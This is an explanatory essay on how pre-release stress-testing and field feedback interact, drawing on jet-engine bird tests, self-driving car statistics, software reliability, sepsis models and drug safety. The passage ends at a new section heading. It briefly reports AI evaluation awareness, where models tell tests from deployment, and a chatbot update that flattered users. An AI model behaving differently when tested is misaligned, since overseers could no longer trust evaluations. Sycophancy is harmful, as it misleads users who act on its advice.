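# How stress-testing before release and feedback from the field interact in AI and other new technologies

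## What are stress-testing and field feedback, and why does each need the other?

Stress-testing and field feedback are two ways of finding out whether a new technology is safe. A stress test puts a system under harder or more concentrated conditions than normal use, to expose failures before release. Field feedback is information about how the system behaves in real use, such as reports of failures and near misses, complaints, and usage records. Makers of aircraft, medicines and software rely on both, and the testing usually comes first.

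A new jet engine goes through both stress-testing and field feedback. Birds sometimes fly into engines, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not certify a new turbofan, the type of engine on most airliners, until its manufacturer has shown that it can survive bird strikes. The regulation, reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), requires a stress test in which the manufacturer works out which bird speed, point of impact and fan speed do the most damage, then simulates an encounter with a flock. Field feedback starts when airlines fly the engine and report bird strikes, damaged blades and shutdowns.

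Those reports are valuable because they provide operational evidence, which is evidence about safety or performance from the conditions the engine was built for. They also reveal the engine's operating profile, meaning the users, tasks and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. For an engine, this covers thrust settings, climb speeds, airports and local bird life. A stress test deliberately over-represents the worst moments compared with that profile. A pass therefore shows that the engine can survive a certain kind of flock. To estimate an accident rate from that result, an engineer must also know how often engines meet such flocks, and at what speed and thrust.

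Safety engineers sort field feedback by how early it arrives. Lagging indicators, such as deaths, measure harm already done, while leading indicators, such as near misses, give some indication of future safety. An example of a near miss is an aircraft engine that swallows a goose and keeps running.

### Why testing normally comes first

New technologies can hurt people who never agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car under test killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Sutcliffe and von Kameke (2018) reported that developers suspended many trials afterwards. Medical research usually protects people through informed consent, but the philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that consent is hard to apply to technology. Nobody can list everyone a new machine might affect, and asking each of them would give every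 person a veto, however much everyone else would benefit. The information people would need to consent may not exist yet. Van de Poel instead proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with fifteen other conditions. The first is that developers exhaust the other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests, before they introduce the technology into society.

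Some failures also cannot be repaired. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) gives the examples of asbestos and DDT, whose dangers emerged only after a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards. Testing before such a release is the developer's last chance to hold anything back.

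Companies also have financial and legal reasons to test before release. A company whose untested product injures someone can expect a claim for damages, and test records are part of a company's defence. In some industries the law forbids use without prior evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) cites airworthiness certificates for aircraft and American or European regulatory approval for medicines, and criticises the lack of a similar requirement for AI. That criticism was broadly fair at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

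### The circular dependency

Some of the evidence a developer needs before release comes only from use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes this problem. A developer of self-driving cars must eventually decide whether to put them on public roads. If the standard is that the cars should kill fewer people than human drivers do, the developer needs an estimated death rate below that of human drivers, and enough confidence in the estimate to rule out a much higher rate.

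Simulation, analysis and supervised road tests can produce the estimate but not the necessary confidence in it, because fatal crashes are so rare that a sufficient road test would probably run to billions of miles. Only a large fleet in ordinary service covers such distances, so, in Koopman and Wagner's words, "the only way to resolve uncertainty is to deploy". The developer, however, needs that confidence before it can justify deployment.

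The developer in this story may be competent, and the car may be safer than a human driver, but there isn't yet enough evidence to justify believing it. One measure of that justification is the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the evidence so far supports a required probability of no accident. The horizon is short before launch, and it lengthens mostly through driving. Software updates add to the problem. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is safe enough and, apart from recalls, will need no further changes. A self-driving car changes with every update, and Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone could afford to repeat a full-scale road trial each time. Starting small doesn't remove the circularity either, since someone must still judge the car safe enough for the small start. Koopman and Wagner propose accepting a well-founded expectation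 of safety at launch, provided that strict monitoring follows.

Everyone knows that cars crash, and testing is needed to find out how often, but developers of AI models may not even know which hazards to look for. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, and engineers traditionally begin one by listing every hazard before the system operates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test under conditions resembling deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar point about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and recommends clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting them.

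An engine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in the field, even when the test closely copies field conditions.

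How much a developer can establish before release, without field experience, depends on what the developer wants to claim. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that the evidence required should grow with the role a system is meant to play. A tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a chatbot that acts as someone's personal adviser for years, and no test of single answers can support a claim about years of use. Even long field experience may not be enough for some claims. Van de Poel notes that nuclear power has more than fifty years of operating experience, which is plenty for some questions but very little for the storage of waste over 10,000 years.

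### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Forty years before Koopman and Wagner, David Collingridge described a wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge's dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

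Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it had no way to foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features Collingridge associated with technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

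Both problems arise because people learn about a technology by using it, but they raise different questions. Koopman and Wagner ask whether a developer knows enough to be allowed to put its car on the road. Collingridge asked whether people can still fix what is wrong with a technology once they know about it. The two problems also involve different kinds of ignorance. A trial fleet of cars in 1908 would have produced decent figures on breakdowns and collisions, but it would hardly have revealed what millions of exhaust pipes do to a city's air.

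More use also has opposite effects on the two problems. It eases the one Koopman and Wagner describe, since every mile narrows the uncertainty, but worsens the one Collingridge describes, since every sale entrenches the technology further. A sensible introduction of a new technology therefore needs enough use to learn from, but not so much that the lesson comes too late. Collingridge's book is little help in finding this middle range. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

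Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo the damage just as fast. Software often comes close to this. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Three days later the company began a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version after a fault is found. The response was fast, but it did nothing for anyone who had acted on bad advice in the meantime.

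Croy raises a serious objection to the remedy. Monitoring and reversibility cost money, and how much to spend on them depends on how likely and how grave the mistakes will be. Collingridge held that nobody can know this at the start. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring the air. Croy concludes that the dilemma overstates our ignorance, since most technologies allow some prediction, and that developers should keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue. This seems right, and it gives stress tests a second use, because even a test that cannot prove a system safe may show where monitoring and rollback are worth paying for.

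History also provides evidence against the bleakest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes three kinds of success. First, many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, such as through emissions and waste, which regulators can foresee even when the technology is new. Second, accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to foresee, but competent organisations run the systems and engineers have built in layers of backup. Third, control has tended to work better when the risk comes from scientific research itself than when it comes from technology deployed afterwards. The article finds control hardest where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined, or where the risk depends on how people respond to it.

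General-purpose AI fits that last description rather well. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI worsens the dilemma because it changes quickly, its workings are opaque, it spreads across many sectors at once and its failures can cascade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench useless rules, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence for regulation leads to systematic neglect of some risks. The effect of missing evidence depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. It delays a new aircraft engine, because the maker must show that the engine is safe before anyone flies with it, but it delays regulation where a government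 must first show that a product is harmful.

### How field experience shapes the tests

Testers also need field experience to know what to test. The bird rules show this over more than two decades. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000) revised them to match the threat that aircraft were meeting in service. In 2007 the agency added requirements for flocking birds heavier than 1.15 kilograms because, as the FAA (2013) later explained, the existing tests did not specifically address birds of that size or their growing numbers.

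On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet while climbing out of New York. Both engines took in at least two birds and lost all thrust, and the aircraft came down on the Hudson River. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains what the test for medium-sized flocking birds had missed. Manufacturers ran it at full take-off thrust, which is ideal for testing the fan blades at the front of the engine but reveals little about the core, the inner part behind the fan. A fast-spinning fan flings a bird outwards, away from the core. In a climb the fan turns more slowly and the aircraft flies faster, so more of the bird reaches the core. Flight 1549's fans were turning at about 82 percent. Fan blades had also grown wider since the FAA introduced the test, and wider blades push still more of the bird outwards.

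The test setting that looked harshest was the wrong one for the part that failed, and regulators reconsidered it only after an accident. In the new test, manufacturers fire a bird at 261 knots into an engine whose fan is turning at the lowest speed expected in a climb through 3,000 feet. The test took effect in June 2023, more than fourteen years after the accident. The FAA estimated its benefits over 27 years at $73.7 million, not far above its costs of $64.0 million, with future sums discounted at seven percent a year. Regulators cannot add a test for everything that might happen, and field feedback helps them choose which tests to add.

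The ChatGPT episode followed the same course in days. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company admitting that it had no specific pre-release evaluation to track it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to look at tone and style. It took complaints from users to make testing for sycophancy a priority. The company then promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to expand its evaluations and let more users try new versions before deployment.

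Leading indicators, such as near misses, matter because they can help developers improve a test before an accident happens. Koopman and Wagner insist that a developer should investigate every incident, including near misses, rather than wait for fatal crashes to form a trend. If near misses greatly outnumber crashes, engineers can find and fix the causes faster than deaths accumulate.

### Four partial ways out

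Developers have four main ways to get some operational evidence before they commit to full release. A pilot deployment is real use on a limited scale, run partly to learn whether wider use is justified. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or reverse. In software, the first small stage is called the canary release, and engineers compare its behaviour with that of the old version. Replay feeds recorded field data to a new version. The related shadow mode runs the new version on live inputs and records its outputs without acting on them. A test sandbox is an isolated environment in which a system can act without affecting the outside world. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a scheme in which a regulator supervises limited trials, sometimes under relaxed rules.

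## How much can testing before release prove?

Pilots, staged rollouts, replay and sandboxes matter more because developers usually can't run a long enough test for rare failures before release, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, such as a mile of driving or a conversation, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If it passes them all, a high failure rate becomes implausible, and statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have given this result less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. Ruling out a failure rate worse than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate worse than one in a million takes about 3 million.

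Engineers call this 95 percent confidence. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, it means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the system is better than the limit, but that chance also depends on how likely a good system seemed before the test.

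If a hypothetical chatbot gets through 100,000 test conversations without a harmful answer, its developer can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to about 3,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a harmful answer, equal to three days of public use. These figures assume that the test conversations match how the public uses the chatbot and that the chatbot doesn't change.

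### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

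Driving those 275 million miles would answer only the easiest version of the question. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for testers to measure their failure rate precisely, and to show that it is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. The times in the table are for the same hundred cars.

| Event counted | To show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures in the test | To measure the cars' own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals human drivers' | To show a rate 20 percent better than human drivers' |
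|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

So a developer can learn a fair amount about crashes before release but very little about deaths. Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of test driving to show it.

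Aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from aiming for less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, and dividing that among the perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause one on a large aircraft. By the 3/p rule, proving that a single condition meets the target takes 3 billion flight hours without that failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by a thousand aircraft.

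### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers can often justify such numbers for hardware without centuries of test flights. They measure how often individual parts wear out, then add backups and calculate the chance that all of them fail together. This works for physical breakdowns but doesn't account for design mistakes, and all software faults are design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could confirm ultra-high reliability in complex software before use.

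Their central calculation is for an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before the program had an even chance of lasting another billion.

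Fixing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to build up confidence again afterwards.

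Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and a voting mechanism overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason: an input that makes one team's program fail is probably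 a hard input, and so likely to make another's fail too. Testing can't establish independence at the required level either, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably run for a century without doing so.

For aircraft software, regulators fell back on evidence of good engineering practice instead of a measured failure rate. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. British nuclear guidelines never let plant designers assume that software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to supply separate safety mechanisms as well. That failure rate can be tested with about 30,000 failure-free demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues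 that measuring software reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The pessimism of 1993 about extreme targets is no reason to avoid measuring modest ones.

### What prior knowledge buys

The calculations so far ignore what a developer knew before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) accounts for that knowledge. Suppose a developer is already 90 percent confident that its car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. For the other 10 percent, the method makes the most cautious assumption, that the car is very slightly worse than a human driver, because an unsafe car of that kind is the hardest to detect.

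The developer therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe. Being 95 percent sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car a hundred times safer than a human driver would almost certainly do so, while the slightly unsafe car would have about a 47 percent chance. That distance is about a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. If the developer is only 10 percent confident beforehand, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

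The saving is real, but it depends on having 90 percent confidence before the road test, which raises that only to 95 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could get this initial confidence from simulation, the record of similar systems, and careful checking of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence a track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90 percent, but here each success means a car shown to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, and showing that by driving alone would take about 27.5 billion miles per car. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini concedes that few people would yet believe prior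 claims this strong, and suggests that developers first seek confidence about a shorter period of use.

### Raising the failure rate under test

Stress-testing raises p, the failure rate in the 3/p rule, which reduces the number of trials needed. If the tester knows by what factor the stress makes failures more frequent, a short test can replace a long one.

For electronic components, the usual method is heat. Many forms of chemical ageing follow the Arrhenius equation, which gives an acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

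AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Eₐ is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the ageing process responds to heat. *Acceleration factor*, a page in the documentation for the Python library `reliability`, gives the example of a component that normally runs at 60 °C, is tested at 100 °C and has an activation energy of 1.2 electronvolts. The factor is 88.3, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent about ten years of use.

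The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value were 0.6 electronvolts, the factor would drop to 9.4, and the same 1,000 hours would represent about thirteen months. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* warns that when engineers assume the activation energy, that assumption alone determines the factor. Engineers can do better by running components to failure at several temperatures and estimating the energy from the results. Even then, they must assume that the same ageing process causes failures in the oven and in use, and that the equation holds down to normal temperatures. A fault caused by vibration may never appear in the oven.

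Software does not age, and Littlewood and Strigini note that it usually fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme. They think stress-testing software helps find bugs but does little to measure reliability. Testers can sometimes save time by feeding a program inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard would take 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already handles about ten inputs a second, so the test cannot be sped up and would take more than a million years. Testers must also check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

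Simulation allows a different kind of acceleration, called importance sampling. The tester runs dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur in reality, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a child runs into the road in heavy rain on one trip in a million, and a simulated car hits the child in 10 out of 1,000 runs of that scenario. Multiplying 1 percent by one in a million gives an estimate of one such collision per 100 million trips. Estimating that rate by simulating randomly chosen trips would take hundreds of millions of runs.

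Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a more elaborate method that moves step by step from ordinary conditions towards failures. They tested it on two simulated rockets landing in gusty wind. The design goal was to miss the landing pad less than once in 100,000 attempts, and the better rocket missed about 2.3 times. With the same number of simulations, the new method could show that this rocket fell short of the goal, while random sampling could not. The new method's average squared error was about a hundredth of that of random sampling. They also compared two programs for driving a simulated racing car. The programs had almost identical average scores, but one had disastrous runs more than twice as often.

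Importance sampling depends on accurate estimates of how often each condition occurs in real use. If children run into rainy roads ten times as often as the tester believed, the estimated collision rate is ten times too low. Sinha and colleagues assume that these frequencies are known, and warn that a gap between simulation and reality could make developers overconfident. One of their experiments shows that even a small departure from assumed conditions can matter. Other researchers had proved mathematically that a controller for a simulated car would perform well from any starting position within a certain range, provided the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added tiny variations in starting speed, the controller fell short about 16 times in a million.

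### Many different rare events

Both the simulator and the weights leave out events that nobody has thought of or recorded. Koopman and Wagner argue that such events can be common as a group even if each one is rare. They imagine a developer that records 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and checks the simulator with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in the recordings. If it is missing, simulating more miles from the same recordings will not add it.

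Suppose there are 1,000 different events of this kind. The recordings would miss about 370 of them, and cars in service would meet one of the missed events about every 270,000 miles. If one in a hundred of these encounters were fatal, the missed events alone would cause a death every 27 million miles, which is more than three times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Yet the developer's 10-million-mile road test would have about a 70 percent chance of ending without a death.

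A long enough test on ordinary roads would catch the problem, because the 3/p rule covers failures of every kind, including those nobody has imagined. A stress test built from a list of known dangers is faster but doesn't cover dangers missing from the list, and the developer can't easily complete that list. In this example, the road test would produce about 37 encounters with unrecorded events. Even if engineers corrected the car's response to every one, about nine-tenths of the missing kinds of event would remain unaddressed.

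## What does field use reveal that tests miss?

Besides rare events, tests miss many failures that appear soon after a machine reaches the field, under conditions its users meet every day. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) investigated why engineers had not found such failures earlier in two machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One machine, the profiler, used a laser to check the tiny dots of solder paste on a circuit board. The other, the component placer, used a robot arm and a camera to set chips on those dots.

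In interviews, von Hippel and Tyre learned of 27 problems that had appeared in use, seemed serious enough to repair, and had been diagnosed by engineers. Of these, 22 had surprised both designers and users. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre worked out whether the information that could have prevented it was available during design.

| Where the information was during design | Surprises | Example |
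|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 5 | Some circuit boards were yellow |
| Known to the designers, but unused | 10 | Chips slid sideways on real solder paste |
| Not yet in existence; users created it later | 5 | Operators wanted a quicker way to adjust positions |
| Not yet in existence; other engineers created it later | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards confused the laser |

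So the designers could in principle have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises, and in ten cases they already had the facts but no reason to think those facts mattered. A circuit board has many properties, such as colour, weight and flexibility. Its colour became relevant only when the designers decided to guide the robot arm by camera, and yellow was a problem only for the camera and lighting they chose. Engineers often change such choices during a project, and each change alters which facts matter.

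The sample is small, comes from one company and leaves out undiagnosed problems, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But weapons, medicines and clinical software have similar problems.

### The wrong operating profile

The yellow boards are a simple case of a mistaken operating profile. The factory had sent the designers green sample boards, so the designers assumed that all boards were green. Factory staff knew that some were yellow but didn't know that colour mattered. The camera worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory.

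Weapons testing shows how large the effect can be. The US military uses developmental tests to check a new system against its specification, then operational tests to see how typical military users manage with it in realistic conditions. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares the two kinds of test for 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004, and warns that developmental tests often give optimistic estimates of reliability. The council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) reports that systems typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. It also cites a finding from 2000 that 80 percent of recent Army systems had failed to reach even half their required reliability in operational tests.

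The council's 2015 report gives four likely reasons for the gap. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, leave out enemy countermeasures, replace some functions with computer models, and follow a script that the operators often know in advance. (Evaluation awareness in AI models creates a similar problem without a script.)

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, told the council about a vehicle whose turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate in the developmental test. In that test, the contractor's technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew power from the base. Reweighting the results to match the expected mix of missions raised the turret's share to 23.9 percent. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle around on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4 percent.

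If the rest of the vehicle failed at the same rate in both tests, turret failures were about 17 times as frequent in the operational test as in the developmental one. Reweighting, which corrects for how often each condition occurs, explains less than a fourfold increase. It can't show how a moving vehicle behaves if the test vehicle never moved.

Incentives may also explain part of the gap. The council's 2006 report describes a funding system that punished programmes for early failures, so contractors and officials tended to test under conditions where a system would do well. Operational tests provide a check on this but need staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational testing office in 2025. The Government Accountability Office,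 which audits federal agencies, warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the auditors identified a risk but did not confirm any case.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Software that works at one hospital can do badly at another, partly because the patients differ. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A common measure of such a model is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

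Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent studies of 922,754 patients and found a score of 0.65. In one of those studies, scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic's definition of sepsis was part of the problem, along with differences between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. When Michigan researchers applied a more clinical definition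 and removed alerts that came after a doctor had intervened, the model scored 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned the new version this way. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. But at a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis.

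The first sepsis model may be an unusually bad case. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models for intensive care, found that performance tended to fall at new hospitals, but by less than earlier studies had suggested. AUROC can understate the drop, according to the review. In one sepsis-prediction contest, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions scored worse than making no predictions at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

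### Users who adapt

Five of the surprises in the factory machines arose because users changed how they worked. The component placer's operators typed in coordinates for each chip whenever they set up a new board design. They had to adjust chip positions very often, and rather than retype the coordinates, as everyone had assumed they would, they found an obscure command several menus down that shifted a chip by a given amount. Nobody knew this command would matter until the operators had used the machine and asked the designers to make the command easier to reach.

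Users can also adapt in ways that make a system less useful. Hospitals often mute a sepsis alert for a while after staff judge it to be false. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute with data from three Boston-area hospitals. When they evaluated each prediction separately, muting lowered the revised model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis.

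Users solve problems of their own, and their solutions change what they need from a machine. Von Hippel and Tyre think designers are very unlikely to foresee such changes. The engineers of the first supersonic aircraft did not know all the stresses it would meet, but they knew that the laws of nature would stay the same while they worked. Designers have no such assurance about users' needs. Misuse is equally hard to foresee, because people choose their methods after seeing what the product can do.

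### Interaction with other systems

To save money, testers often replace part of a system's surroundings with something simpler. The designers of the component placer knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because using paste in the laboratory would have meant the expense of complying with hazardous-materials rules. In the factory, the paste formed mounds firm enough to push a chip sideways if its legs landed on the slopes. Military testers run a similar risk when they use computer models for some of a weapon's functions. The council suggests that this may be why faults in the connections between systems often first appear in operational tests.

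Some months after the profiler arrived, other engineers slightly thinned the plastic film on top of the circuit boards to solve an unrelated problem. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. Even in an accurate copy of the factory, a test before installation could have caught this only if someone had thought to vary the film's thickness.

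### Wear and scale

Some failures take longer to appear than a test lasts. The National Research Council notes that military prototypes run only briefly in operational tests, so these tests are poor at finding metal fatigue, ageing and damage from the environment. Testers can get some early warning by measuring wear, for example on vehicle treads or machine-gun barrels. The council also wants the military to keep tracking systems in the field, because a change of supplier, material or manufacturing method can alter reliability after the last test.

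Long use can also lead to savings. Von Hippel and Tyre cite the economist Nathan Rosenberg's finding that maintaining a jet engine may cost only 30 percent as much after a decade in service as it did at first, because its users have learned so much about it.

Other failures are too rare to show up reliably in a test. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no cases, but if a million people take the drug later, about a hundred will develop liver failure.

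In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues measured how often new risks come to light after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (prominent warnings on a drug's label) and 59 safety announcements. These affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, and the median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

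Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, after adjustment for other characteristics, and biological medicines had 1.9 times the rate of conventional ones. Accelerated approval was also associated with more events. Drugs the agency approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of others, which might suggest rushed decisions. But drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate, perhaps because the evidence for them was clearer.

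These numbers count regulatory actions, so they don't measure how many patients were harmed. They also don't separate rare side effects from ones that are slow to appear, or from harm to kinds of patients the trials excluded. They do show that new safety concerns are common after approval, although few led to a drug's withdrawal.

### Opponents who respond

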